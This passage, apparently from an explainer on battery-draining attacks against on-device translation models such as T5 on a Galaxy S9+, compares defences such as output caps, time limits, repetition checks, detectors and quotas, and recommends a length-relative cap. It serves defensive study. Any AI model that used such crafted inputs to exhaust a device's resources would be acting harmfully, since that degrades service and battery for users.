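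Neither Google's overview nor the Apple replies describe a stricter limit for a phone that is hot or in low-power mode. An app could add one, for example by lowering its output cap when the battery falls below 20 percent. The quotas cover only the phone maker's model, so they wouldn't have affected T5 on the Galaxy S9+. Developers who supply their own model have to build all of these protections themselves.

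The wearable device that Rabatin and colleagues used gives each part of its software a computing budget. If the translator exceeds its budget, the device suspends it for a while. This keeps the translator from crowding out other software, but it still has to finish its work later, so the user waits longer and the device may save little energy.

### Which measures limit the drain?

| Measure | What it limits | What users can lose |
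|---|---|---|
| Flat output cap | work per input | the end of a long translation |
| Cap relative to input length | work per input | the end of a translation much longer than its source |
| Time limit | work and waiting time per input | ordinary translations on slow or hot phones |
| Repetition check | neither work per input nor total work; it stops only loops | text that really repeats |
| Forced finalisation | neither; it limits how long text stays provisional | possibly some accuracy |
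| Detector | neither; it blocks inputs it recognises | ordinary sentences that it flags |
| Quota on requests | number of requests, but not the work in each | time, after many requests |
| Quota on battery use | total work per app | AI features until the quota resets |
| Foreground rule | neither; it prevents unattended use | translations prepared in advance |

For a translation app, the best first defense is a cap on output length based on the length of the source text. It works without knowledge of the attack, also stops translations that run on by accident, and takes almost no computation. If the cap stopped the S9+ sentence at 87 tokens, 100 crafted translations would use 2 to 4 percent of the battery instead of 10.

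A chat app can't rely on the same rule, because a short question may need a long answer. It would have to depend more on a visible stop button, a repetition check and a quota on battery use.
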